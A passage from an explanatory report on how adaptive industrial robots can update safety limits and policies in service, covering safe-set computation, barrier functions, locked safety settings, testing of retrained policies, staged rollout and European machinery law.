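A fixed safety distance can become too short even if the robot learns nothing. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a robot needs 1.90 metres at release. Later, its reaction time has risen by 60 milliseconds, its braking deceleration has fallen from 2.0 to 1.2 m/s², and dirt or wear has added 10 cm to the sensing uncertainty. It now needs 2.86 metres. If a person stands 2.0 metres away, a monitor that still uses the old figure reports 10 cm to spare when the robot is 86 cm too close. Most of the increase, 70 cm, comes from the weaker brakes.

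A limit can also be needlessly strict. If one number has to cover the heaviest load, the hottest brakes and the dirtiest lens, makers will choose a large one, and the robot will stop for people it could have passed safely. Yang and colleagues point out that a wider separation may reduce tasks per hour or take up more floor space.

However, a frozen rule can still set different distances for different conditions. The makers could measure the arm's stopping time with no load, 3 kg and 5 kg, at several speeds, and store the results in a table that the robot cannot change. The monitor would then use the table to set the distance for the current speed and load, using the 5 kg row whenever the load was uncertain. At 0.25 m/s, with the same deceleration as before, the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and the distance shrinks from 1.42 to 0.68 metres. The makers can still test every row before release. The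 table can't account for gradual wear unless maintenance staff measure the stopping time regularly and replace the table when it is out of date.

### Recomputing the safe set in service

Some researchers go further and let the robot work out for itself which situations are safe. A safe set contains every state from which some sequence of commands keeps the robot out of danger. For a vehicle driving at speed v towards a wall, with a braking deceleration a, the safe set contains all distances greater than v²/(2a). Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for computing such sets for more complicated machines. It assigns each state x the value

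V(x) = max over commands of the minimum over time of l,

where l is the distance to danger, negative inside the danger zone. V(x) is therefore the closest the robot will come to danger if it does its best to stay away, and the state is safe if V(x) is not negative.

The computation is usually too slow to repeat in service, and its result depends on numbers such as the robot's mass. Shih, Meier and Rai (2020), in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, use a faster approximation:

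1. In simulation, they train a safety policy that steers away from obstacles for many possible values of the unknown quantity, such as the mass at the end of an arm.
2. In service, the software keeps a best estimate of that quantity and a range of two standard deviations on either side.
3. At each step, it simulates the safety policy for values across the range and takes the worst result.
4. If even the worst result stays clear of the obstacle by a set margin, the robot may take any action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.
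5. The software updates the estimate from the movement that follows, and the range usually narrows.

The proof requires that the true value lie within the range and that the range be a finite list of values, each of which the software checks. Real masses vary continuously, so the software checks closely spaced samples instead, and Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer holds. A range of two standard deviations would also miss the true value about 5% of the time, even if the statistical model were exactly right.

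The method was tested in simulation, with 200 trials per condition. The table shows how often each robot avoided the obstacle from difficult starting positions under the higher of two uncertainty levels.

| Simulated robot | Fixed safe set based on a wrong value | Safe set updated online |
|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 85% | 99.5% |
| Three-joint arm | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Three-joint arm with damping | 64.5% | 87% |
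| Quadrotor drone | 85% | 95% |

Updating helped in all four cases, but the undamped three-joint arm still hit the obstacle in most trials. From random starting positions, the differences were small, and the damped arm and the drone did slightly worse with updates.

The comparison also omits the option a cautious maker would choose, a fixed set with a wide allowance for error. The fixed set in these trials used a single wrong value with no allowance. Shih and colleagues tested a wide fixed set in a separate demonstration with a simulated car. The set allowed for speeds between 1.2 and 2.4 m/s, and the car's true speed was 2.0 m/s. The car avoided the obstacle but turned away so early that it missed its goal, whereas the car with online updates reached the goal. This is evidence that updating makes a robot more useful, but it doesn't show that updating makes a robot safer than a wide fixed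 margin does.

Another difficulty is that each update took 0.17 seconds for the two-joint arm and 0.25 seconds for the three-joint arm. A person walks 40 cm in 0.25 seconds, so the protective distance would have to allow for that delay.

Robots also need to update a safe set when they discover new obstacles. In the lecture *Updating Safety Online*, Bajcsy compares three ways of doing this for a simulated vehicle. Recomputing the whole set took 51.7 seconds, starting from the previous solution took 12.5, and recomputing only the affected region took 0.9. Starting from the previous solution is conservative, because the result never includes a state that the full calculation would exclude. But the guarantees assume static surroundings and perfect perception within the robot's field of view. During even the fastest update, a walking person would cover 1.44 metres, more than the arm's entire protective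 distance.

### A proved limit that loosens with knowledge

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), experts do the difficult reasoning offline by proving that a rule is safe for any values of certain bounds. In service, the software sets those bounds from measurements and uses the rule as a shield, overriding any command from a learned controller that it cannot show to be safe.

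One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. If the strongest braking command is B, the train is certain to brake at no less than

b = θ_low B − φ_high,

where θ_low is the lowest plausible value of θ and φ_high the highest plausible value of φ. Suppose B is 1 m/s², θ_low is 0.6 and φ_high is 0.1 m/s². Then b is 0.5 m/s², and a train travelling at 20 m/s needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements later raise θ_low to 0.8 and lower φ_high to 0.05, b rises to 0.75 and the stopping distance falls to 267 metres. The shield can let the train keep its speed for another 133 metres.

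The guarantee is probabilistic, and it requires the equation to be correct, the two unknowns to stay constant, and the measurement noise to follow a known distribution. In this example, the software replaces a bound only when the new one is tighter, so the shield can become more permissive but never less. That makes sense for a fixed property of the train, but it would be dangerous for brakes that work well in the morning and fade in the afternoon, because the shield would still allow the shorter distance based on the morning's measurements. In another example, Feng and colleagues let the slope of the track vary. The bound then loosens as the train moves away from where it took the measurement, at a rate that depends on how quickly the slope can change. A similar rule for brakes would need a proven limit on how quickly they can fade.

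### Barrier functions and SafeDPA

A control barrier function slows a robot gradually as it approaches a limit. Let h be the measured distance minus the required distance. The controller allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive constant. If κ is 2 per second and the robot has 0.4 metres to spare, that surplus may shrink by at most 0.8 m/s. With 0.1 metres to spare, it may shrink by at most 0.2 m/s. The surplus approaches zero but never becomes negative, provided that the equations of motion are right and the robot can always carry out the command.

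Adaptive versions allow for an unknown quantity in those equations. Suppose the warehouse robot approaches a shelf with 0.4 metres to spare, and its actual speed may be 0.9 to 1.1 times the commanded speed. The controller has to assume 1.1, so it can command at most 0.73 m/s. If learning reduces the upper bound to 1.02, it can command up to 0.78 m/s. The guarantee holds as long as the true ratio stays below the bound, but a worn encoder or a wrongly learned wheel radius could push the ratio above it.

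*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the method to the protective distance. The controller predicts how close the person and the robot would come if the robot began to stop now. It assumes the person's acceleration towards the robot stays constant, and the robot moves at a constant speed while reacting and then brakes at a constant rate. Real people move less smoothly, and the design relies on the fixed allowance C to cover the difference. The allowance would have to be larger if hot brakes weakened partway through a stop.

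SafeDPA (safe deep policy adaptation) combines a barrier function with a learned policy. Xiao, He and colleagues (2023) train the policy and a model of the robot's motion in simulation, then fine-tune the model with a small amount of real data. The robot infers the current conditions from its recent movement, much as RMA does, and the barrier function corrects any command that the model predicts to be unsafe. Its guarantee depends on the size of the model's errors. On a small radio-controlled car facing unfamiliar disturbances, the researchers report a safety rate 300% higher than that of other methods. That is a large improvement, but a fourfold rise from 20%, for example, would still leave one run in five unsafe.

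### Conformal prediction and quiet periods

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts a margin according to how often recent predictions have failed. Suppose the robot predicts where a person will be a moment later and keeps a margin q around the prediction. One simple version updates the margin after every prediction by

q_new = q + η(e − α),

where e is 1 if the person ended up outside the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the target failure rate, and η sets the step size. Adding up the updates over T predictions gives

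average of e = α + (q_final − q_start)/(ηT).

If prediction errors have a maximum size, q cannot grow without limit, and the last term shrinks towards zero as T increases. The long-run failure rate therefore approaches α, however people behave. Ordinary conformal prediction cannot guarantee this when the site changes, because it requires past and future data to be interchangeable.

However, an average failure rate is a poor guarantee for a person standing next to a robot. With a target of 1% and ten predictions a second, the method permits 360 failures an hour, and they may all happen when the aisle is busiest. The margin also shrinks after every successful prediction. With η = 0.1 metres, it shrinks by 1 mm each time, so 30 seconds without a failure reduce it by 30 cm. The next failure adds back only about 10 cm, and only after the person has moved outside the margin. This shrinkage during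 quiet periods is the danger described in the case for freezing. The method could still be useful for planning a comfortable route around people, provided the robot also keeps a frozen protective distance.

### Letting the robot tighten its limits

A common compromise lets the robot make its limits stricter in service but never looser than the tested values. For the arm at the packing bench, the monitor would use

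S_used = max(1.42 m, S_estimated).

The arm keeps the tested distance of 1.42 metres when the software estimates 1.14, but increases it to 1.63 metres when a temperature sensor indicates hot brakes and the estimate rises to that value. A mistake in the learning can therefore cause unnecessary stops but cannot reduce the distance below 1.42 metres. The arm is still unsafe if the software fails to detect hot brakes, because 1.42 metres is then too short.

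The makers also have to decide whether a tightened limit can return to its tested value. If it can, the distance goes back to 1.42 metres when the brakes cool, and a false alarm has little effect. If it can't, every false alarm leaves the robot slightly more restricted until an authorised person resets the limit. Automatic return is reasonable for a temporary cause that the robot can measure, such as temperature. After a sign of lasting damage, such as an unexpectedly long stop, the stricter limit should stay until a technician has inspected the brakes.

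Even temporary tightening can cause needless stops. Suppose a packer normally stands 1.6 metres from the arm. If the required separation is 1.42 metres, the arm can work, but at 1.63 it stops and stays stopped. If glare from plastic film raises the estimated position uncertainty from 10 to 50 cm, the required separation becomes 1.82 metres, and the arm stops even though the packer has not moved. Yang and colleagues treat a steady stream of false alarms as a defect in the monitor, because operators eventually stop paying attention to alarms they can't act on. Workers who lose an hour a day to needless stops may also look for a way to bypass the sensor.

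Slowing down is often better than stopping. If the hot arm slows from 1.0 to 0.84 m/s, it can stop within the original 1.42 metres, and the packer can keep working. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which the robot's speed rises steadily from zero at the edge of a protective field to full speed at the edge of a surrounding warning field. If those edges were at 1.42 and 2.42 metres, the arm would run at half speed when a person was 1.92 metres away. If hot brakes moved the inner edge to 1.63 metres, the arm would run at 37% of full speed at that distance.

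A stricter limit can also be dangerous. A lower limit on grip force protects fingers but may cause the gripper to drop a box. A robot that stops as soon as it crosses a tightened limit may block a fire exit or halt with a load above someone's hands. Fogliazza and colleagues found this kind of danger around emergency stops. Moving to a supposedly safer place can be worse than stopping. Yang and colleagues cite a driverless taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian along the street because its software misjudged the situation and pulled over instead of staying where it was. The makers therefore need to test both the limit itself and what the robot does after the limit tightens, in each place where that could happen.

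For these reasons, Yang and colleagues call for an assessment whenever a stricter threshold changes how the robot operates or how many alarms it produces, rather than leaving tightening entirely to the robot. Loosening a safety-relevant threshold requires a recorded decision by whoever is responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

Sometimes no setting is both safe and practical. In one of their examples, a robot's position error must not exceed 0.50 metres, is normally up to 0.10 metres, and grows by at most 0.02 metres a day as dust collects on the sensor. If maintenance takes up to seven days to respond, the alarm must sound at 0.36 metres or earlier. If the error can instead grow by 0.08 metres a day, it could increase by 0.56 metres in a week, so no alarm level would leave enough time. At that rate, guaranteeing a response within three days would allow an alarm at 0.26 metres. The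 remedy is faster maintenance or a cleaner site, because learning a different alarm level cannot solve the problem.

Data from service can still help people choose better limits. The robot-cell method uses cameras to map how often people occupy each spot, then proposes a new layout of the safety zones and compares it with the old one on cost, cycle time and use of space. Engineers can review the proposal before anyone installs it, but they would still need to allow for people stepping where nobody stood during the recording.

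### Passwords and checksums

Industrial robot makers already separate safety settings from ordinary programs. On Universal Robots arms, a password protects the safety settings, and the control screen displays a checksum, a short code calculated from all those settings. If somebody changes the protective distance from 1.42 to 1.14 metres, the checksum changes. FANUC's safety software requires a code number before it applies new safety parameters, and it keeps signature numbers that reveal changes.

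The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 turns this practice into detailed requirements. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it has clauses on setting safety parameters in software, including checksums, identifiers, configuration verification, and protection against unauthorised changes. The 2011 edition had no comparable clauses. The new edition also requires makers and integrators to assess cyber threats, since an attacker who could switch off a safety function over the network could injure someone.

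For the packing-bench arm, an engineer would enter the settings, test the stopping distance, and record the settings' checksum with the test results. At every start, the safety monitor would recalculate the checksum and keep the motors disabled if it differed from the recorded one. The learning software would have no password and no permission to write to the memory that holds the settings.

A checksum shows that the settings have not changed, but not that they are right. If the engineer entered a stopping time of 0.4 seconds for brakes that need 0.5, the checksum would still match. The checksum also covers only the values used to compute it. If the monitor reads its stopping time from the learning software, that figure can fall from 0.4 to 0.3 seconds without changing the checksum. The locked settings therefore have to include every stored value the monitor uses to calculate the distance,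 and the minimum allowed for any value it measures live.

The new edition also defines safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. Such a function makes 0.4 seconds a requirement, and the arm must move more slowly if necessary to meet it. The arm's makers would still have to verify the function with hot brakes and a full load, because a limit calculated from a cool arm's braking would repeat the original error.

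## How does a failure in the field become a tested update?

When a robot fails in the field, engineers record the failure and find its cause. If the policy was at fault, they retrain it offline and test the new version on recordings, in simulation and on a few real robots. They need several kinds of test because each misses some problems. Replaying the failure is easy, but a policy can pass that test and still drop the next box. Simulation often ranks policies well but gives inaccurate failure rates. Tests on real robots give the best evidence, but the robots must handle tens of thousands of boxes to show that dangerous failures are rare.

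Suppose the warehouse robot lifts a 3 kg box wrapped in glossy plastic film. A second later the box slips out of the gripper and lands in the aisle. The robots at this site drop about one box in 2,000, and most of the dropped boxes are wrapped in film.

### What the robot must record

Because the policy is frozen, an engineer with a complete log can rerun the seconds before the drop.

| Record | Use after the drop |
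|---|---|
| Raw images, joint angles, motor currents and gripper force, with times | Shows when the film began to slide, even if the software still registered the box as held |
| The policy's command, the adapter's correction and the final command | Shows which component made the arm lift so fast |
| Every adapted value, such as payload, friction, offsets and noise estimates, plus the policy's memory | The same software acts differently if it believes the load is 0 kg |
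| Software version, including weights, action scaling and safety settings | Identifies what to rerun |
| Outcome, and who or what judged it | Separates a drop from a deliberate release |

One uncompressed 640 × 480 colour camera at 30 frames a second produces about 100 GB an hour, so a robot can keep only the last two minutes in a loop, about 3.3 GB, and save them after a drop, an emergency stop or a human intervention. It should also save a random sample of ordinary lifts, so engineers can see what a successful lift of the same kind of box looks like.

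The log must also match each command with the input that produced it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a mismatch that can occur when a robot's control process crashes and restarts. A command computed from the old process's camera image may arrive late, and the log then pairs it with a new image. No error message appears, and the model trains on the false pair. The system therefore labels every message with the process that sent it and discards any mismatch.

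In the same system, a crash erases the unfinished episode. This does little harm to training, which has plenty of others, but an accident investigator would want that episode most. A robot near people should write its log to storage that survives a crash.

### Finding the cause

The engineer first runs the log through the version the robot was using when it dropped the box. If the commands differ from the recorded ones, something missing from the log affected the robot. If they match, the engineer can change one value at a time, for example by correcting the payload or the camera position, and see whether the command changes.

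Suppose the payload estimate was right, the camera was in place and the gripper pads were new. The failure happened because the policy lifted a slippery box as fast as a cardboard one, so retraining makes sense. If the pads had been worn, the right fix would have been to replace them, and a retrained policy might only have hidden the wear.

Software can sort failures automatically, but it makes mistakes. The system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, called ROBO-COP, uses one language model to judge each step from the program's code and text output, and another model to check the video. In one case the first model accepted a grasp in which the gripper had closed on air above a cup, but the video model rejected it.

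A failure may also reveal a hazard that the original risk assessment left out. Fogliazza and colleagues measured how often such hazards occurred around their manufacturing robot and found that most arose while the robot worked alone, not during tasks planned as collaboration with a person. A box in a busy aisle could be a hazard of this kind, so the engineer should report it to whoever maintains the risk assessment as well as adding it to the training data.

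### Retraining from deployment data

The robotics company Physical Intelligence retrains its policies on successes and failures alike. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe its method, RECAP, which works in rounds:

1. Robots attempt the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. It gives a large negative value when failure is likely.
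3. The software uses these predictions to calculate whether each recorded action made things better or worse than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the data, with a label marking each action as positive or negative. In use, it always receives the positive label.

The calculation in the third step is

A = (sum of rewards over N steps) + V(after) − V(before),

where V is the predicted value and each step has a reward of −1. Suppose the value function expects 50 more steps when the robot grips the box, so V is −50. If 40 remain after ten steps, A is −10 − 40 + 50 = 0, as expected. If the box is slipping and V has fallen to −200, A is −160. The actions just before the drop therefore get a negative label, although nobody has told the software which movement was wrong.

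Amin and colleagues start each round from the original pretrained weights instead of the latest version, which they found helped to prevent drift. ROBO-COP also retrains from its base policy each time, but a new candidate can then lose a skill that an earlier update added.

RECAP can remove a specific mistake. In one test, a policy often failed to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. The test used one orange T-shirt that always started in the same position, so it doesn't show what happened to the policy's other skills. For box assembly, the first round raised the success rate but reduced the number of boxes finished per hour. The second round raised that number to twice its original level.

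The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* instead takes up to three seconds of recording from just before a failure and searches successful attempts, including those by other robots, for the ten most similar passages. Training then uses those passages more often and never imitates the failed actions. For the dropped box, the method would look for film-wrapped boxes that the fleet had lifted successfully. On phone packaging with 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7%, compared with 64.2% when training chose successful passages at random.

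Wang and colleagues used rewards, as Physical Intelligence did, but updated the policy while the robots worked. The table shows the main results on real robots.

| System | Data from deployment | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Two rounds of 300 attempts | Folding T-shirts and shorts | Over 90% success after one round |
| RECAP | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with human help in each | Assembling boxes | About 90% for folding and for labelling |
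| Learning While Deploying | About 60 robot-hours from 16 robots | Eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea | Average score of 95%, with part marks on long tasks |
| Fleet experience | Up to 96 robots | Five tasks, including arranging flowers and packaging phones | Average success up from 81.0% to 97.3% |
| ROBO-COP | 50 attempts per task | Three tasks with household objects | Average success up from 38.3% to 50.0% |

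More deployment data does not always help. With data from only eight robots, the fleet method made the policy worse at assembling a stool and packaging a phone. The interval between updates also mattered. On phone packaging, sending out new weights every 500 training steps gave 86.7%, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps. Wang and colleagues sent out new weights every 50 steps, which is too often to run a long safety test on each version.

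### When replay is enough

Some updates need little more than a recording. ArduPilot's *Refining Calibration Parameters using a Flight Log* describes a tool that corrects a drone's compass after a flight. The log gives the drone's position and attitude, and a map of the Earth's magnetic field gives the reading that a perfect compass would have produced. The tool then looks for the offset b that minimises the error

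r − b − m

over the whole flight, where r is the recorded reading and m the expected one. In the earlier compass example, where a motor's magnet added 0.05 gauss to every forward reading, an offset of 0.05 brings the readings for north and south into line with the map.

Replay works here because the autopilot's stored offset did not affect the Earth's field at the places the drone visited, although a different offset might have sent the drone along a different path.

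Under ArduPilot's guidance, the recording should cover at least a few minutes of flight with several complete turns, and users should exclude any time on the ground. A remaining heading deviation below 10° is usually acceptable. If the new values would change the heading by more than 20°, something else may be wrong with the vehicle, and the user should investigate before loading them. Testing the new values on a second flight would be fairer than testing them on the flight used to fit them.

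### Why open-loop replay can pass a bad policy

Open-loop replay feeds recorded inputs to a new policy and compares its commands with the recorded ones. The new commands don't affect later images, because the camera recorded those while the old policy controlled the robot. In closed-loop simulation, each new command changes the simulated scene and therefore the next image.

Suppose the hand approaches a box and is e millimetres off centre. The old policy corrects half the error with each command, so it moves the hand by −0.5e. After bad training, the new policy moves it by +0.1e, which makes the error 10% larger each time. In the recording, the old policy kept e below 2 mm, so the two policies' commands never differ by more than 1.2 mm, and the new policy passes a test with a tolerance of 2 mm. When the new policy controls the arm itself, an error of 2 mm grows to 35 mm after 30 commands,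 or three seconds, and the gripper may miss the box.

Replaying the dropped-box recording cannot show whether a slower lift would have prevented the drop. Even if the new policy lifts more slowly, the recorded images still show the fast lift and the box falling. Matching the recorded commands would be a bad sign here, because those commands dropped the box.

Open-loop replay is still worth running because it can show that the new version lifts film-wrapped boxes more slowly and handles cardboard ones as before. It would also quickly expose a mistake in packaging the update, such as the wrong action scaling that ruined Tai's simulated demonstrations.

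To test the grip itself, the engineer needs a closed loop. A conventional simulator calculates the motion from the friction, weight and shape of each object. If the engineer sets the friction between film and rubber too high, every simulated lift will succeed. The engineer should therefore run the old version in the simulator first. If it never drops the box there, the simulator can't test the fix.

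Self-driving companies use closed loops in this way. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) describes simulating how the company's software would have driven in past fatal crashes.

### How well do learned simulators match real robots?

A world model is a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands. It can serve as a simulator without anyone building the scene by hand. To test one, researchers run several policies both in the model and on real robots. They usually report the correlation between the two sets of success rates, which is 1 if plotting one set against the other puts the points exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

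Recent studies report high correlations between simulated and real results. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, used more than 1,600 real trials and found that a video model ranked eight policies accurately. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, and *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), also training the model on scene state raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89.

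*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest figure, 0.98 over six policies. However, its model received whole sequences of commands that each policy had already produced, so the policies never reacted to the model's images. This is a good test of whether the model can predict an outcome, but it doesn't show that the model could test a policy that has never run on a robot.

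Predicted success rates can be wrong even if they correlate perfectly with real ones. *ProWorld*'s best-fitting line is y = 0.82x + 10.5, where x is the real success rate and y the predicted one, both in percent. For a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, the predicted rate would be about 27%, or about 34% if the model's training data contained no failures.

*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) likewise found that both of its models made tasks easier than they were on the real robot. The Google DeepMind model made them harder, so engineers can't apply the same correction to every model.

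Models that predict success too often are a particular problem when the failure is a dropped box. According to *GroundedDream* (2026), a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can overpredict success when a policy departs from them. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the comparison models showed tasks being completed after failed grasps. *RoboWorld* (2026) shows generated objects breaking apart or changing shape once the robot touches them. Its automatic judge also scored the generated videos about one point higher, on average, than people did.

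*GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a good evaluator should preserve a policy's risk profile as well as its success rate and ranking. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar criterion, whether seven world models reproduced how, where and when policies fail. Most of the tests used a conventional simulator in place of the real world.

The best world model's success rates correlated with the simulator's at 0.60, but the correlation was only 0.05 for the stage at which each policy failed, such as grasping or placing. Repeated runs of the simulator agreed with each other at 0.94 and 0.90, so chance does not explain the gap. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of attempts. In one world model, that figure was 6% and most of the failures happened during placing, so engineers relying on it would have tried to fix the wrong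 skill.

The models also missed sudden changes. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes where a policy succeeded much more often in one scene than in the other, and 95% of the predictions underestimated the difference. When they turned a bottle by another 20°, one policy's actual success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. A grip on a film-wrapped box may similarly hold at one angle and fail at a nearby one.

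World models look more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. Google DeepMind's researchers edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace and used a world model to simulate a policy in the altered scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. The researchers then reproduced the unsafe behaviour on a real robot with props. This kind of finding is useful even if the model's success rates are wrong, but a simulation that showed no failures would prove much less.

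### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run would be surprising, so p is probably smaller. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the 3/n limit used earlier for policy updates. At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure therefore show that the failure rate is below 1%, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 such trials. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so 30,000 trials with one failure show only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300.

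*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports a best result of 119 successes in 120 flower arrangements, on two robots that had supplied no training data. With only 120 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. That rate would be alarming if a failure could injure someone, even though it would be good for arranging flowers.

Replayed failures do not fit this formula, because they are not independent. Suppose the engineer takes ten recorded drops and makes 30 variants of each by changing the lighting and the box's position. All 30 variants share the same film, gripper and simulator errors. Survey statisticians allow for such groups with

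n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With n = 300, m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 19. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 15%, not 1%.

Replayed failures don't represent ordinary work either. The engineer chose them because the old version failed, so they include no situations where only the new version would fail. Chance also makes the new version look better than it is. If the old version drops 5% of film-wrapped boxes, it would succeed in about 95% of fresh attempts at the same lift and have an 8% chance of lifting 50 boxes in a row. A perfect score for the new version therefore means little on its own, so the engineer should run both versions on the same lifts.

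Training on the recorded drops makes them an even weaker test, because the policy may learn those particular boxes and get worse at others. ROBO-COP shows that this can happen even with checks in place. It raised average success across ten simulated tasks from 64.8% to 73.8%, but on the three tasks the original policy could already do alone, it reached 80.0%, compared with 89.3% for the same system with a frozen policy.

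To test an update, engineers can keep some of the recorded drops out of training, along with a large random sample of ordinary lifts. They should put all the images from an incident either in training or in the test set, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. The test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If engineers reject ten versions and release the eleventh because it passes, they have in effect tuned the policy to the test, and they need fresh recordings.

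### A trial without control

In the next test, the new version runs on working robots but can't move them. It receives live inputs, and the robot records the new version's commands but follows the old version's. Engineers often call this shadow mode, and a Simplex upgrade begins the same way.

A week on one robot would test the new policy on about 7,000 lifts, with the current boxes and the current dirt on the lens. If the new policy's commands differed greatly from the old policy's in 40 of those lifts, an engineer could watch all 40. The trial would also reveal crashes, slow responses and excessive memory use. As in Simplex, the new software needs a lower processor priority than the version in control.

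But this is still open-loop testing. The old policy's commands determine every image the new policy sees, so the new policy never has to recover from its own mistakes. If the new policy has a memory, it fills with the results of the old policy's actions. A week without problems is a good reason to let the new version move a robot, but it doesn't show how often the new version would drop a box.

### A few robots first

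Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company reviews safety-relevant software updates for its self-driving taxis as rigorously as it reviewed its first release, using twelve acceptance criteria. *Waymo's Closed-Course Facility*, an older page from Let's Talk Self-Driving, describes new software going first to a few vehicles, which the company's most experienced drivers tested on a private track. A warehouse could similarly start with two robots in a closed aisle at night. Records of such reviews and tests would also help with regulators, who may expect evidence for each version.

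Suppose those two robots then return to normal work, each moving 1,000 boxes a day. At the old rate of one drop in 2,000 boxes, they would have only a 5% chance of moving 6,000 boxes without a drop. Three days without a drop would therefore be fair evidence that the new version drops fewer boxes, provided that enough of them had film on them. Showing that a dangerous failure happens less than once in 10,000 boxes would take 15 days without such a failure.

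The makers should decide in advance when to end the trial. Suppose they withdraw the new version if it drops four of its first 2,000 boxes. If it is no worse than the old version, there is about a 2% chance that they will withdraw it by mistake. If it drops boxes five times as often as the old version, there is about a 73% chance that they will withdraw it. With a stricter rule, they would withdraw more bad versions but also more good ones. A single injury or near miss should end the trial, however few boxes have been dropped.

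ROBO-COP automates a trial of this kind. The candidate policy tries each target skill first, and if it fails, the robot falls back on the old policy or a scripted movement. Because the fallback may still complete the task, the software scores the candidate's own attempts separately. It adopts the candidate only if overall success has not fallen by more than a set amount, skills from earlier updates still work, and a language model confirms that the target skills have improved.

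In simulation, these checks rejected five of 12 candidates. Training on a fixed schedule and installing every version gave an average success rate of 65.8%, compared with 64.8% for the frozen policy and 73.8% for ROBO-COP. The checks may not explain all of ROBO-COP's advantage, since it also chose when to train.

On a real arm, ROBO-COP adopted one update, which doubled success on its task from 35% to 70%, and rejected another. Trying the rejected update reduced success only slightly, to 44% over 50 attempts, compared with 46% for a robot whose policy never changed. However, each real trial lasted only ten attempts, which is enough to catch a policy that fails often but not one that injures someone once in 1,000 attempts.

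### Going back to the old version

Rollback is quick only if the robot still has the complete old version, including its action scaling, adapter and safety settings. The robot should also switch at a safe moment. If it switched while holding a box, the old policy would start with an empty memory, from a position its own actions had not produced. The robot can put the box down and stop before switching.

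A robot that returns to the old version can keep a wheel radius it updated under the new one, because the value still describes the same wheel. It should reset an adapter's correction for the new policy's slow lift, because that correction could make the old policy's movements worse.

ROBO-COP has a similar problem with its written notes on which methods work. During a trial, it may record that the learned policy is bad at grasping. If it then restores the old policy, that note describes software that is no longer running. ROBO-COP therefore marks the note as unverified so that later attempts can test it again.

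The old version of the policy can also go out of date. Suppose the site fits softer gripper pads a month after the update. The old policy has never been run with those pads, so going back to it would mean running an untested combination. After any hardware change, the makers need to test the version they would go back to as well as the one in use.

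## What do laws and standards allow to change in service?

From January 2027, European machinery law will let a robot adapt in service as long as the change cannot lead to a hazardous situation. Aviation guidance is much stricter and offers no settled way to approve software that keeps learning in flight. US medical-device law falls between the two and lets the regulator approve a described set of future changes in advance. None of these rules mentions gyroscope offsets or residual adapters, so makers have to work out which legal category each adaptive part belongs to, and one important category, "self-evolving" behaviour, has no agreed meaning.

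### Machinery law from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers industrial machines such as the warehouse robot. Road vehicles and most aviation equipment have their own rules.

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III sets the requirements for control systems. The maker establishes the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules, including during the machine's "learning phase", if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Parameters also must not change "in an uncontrolled way" if that could lead to such a situation.

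These clauses do not ban learning, but whether they allow an update depends on what it could cause. The same update may therefore be lawful in one design and unlawful in another. The test is demanding because it covers what could happen as well as what has happened. If a maker reports that the gyroscope offset stayed small at ten sites, that does not show how large it could become. A hard limit of ±0.2° per second is better evidence, because engineers can test the robot at both ends of the range.

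Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", designed to work with varying levels of autonomy, have three further requirements:

- They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space.
- They must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems.
- It must be possible to correct them at all times, to keep them inherently safe.

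The first requirement covers more than many technical safeguards do. A Simplex monitor that checks only stopping distance would not enforce it, because a robot that takes every box to the wrong bench could pass that check while arguably acting beyond its defined task.

The maker's risk assessment must also cover hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. If an adapter can add at most 0.05 radians per second, the maker can test the largest corrections before release. It is hard to see how anyone could describe the intended evolution precisely enough to assess it when a robot updates 50 million weights.

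### What the robot has to record

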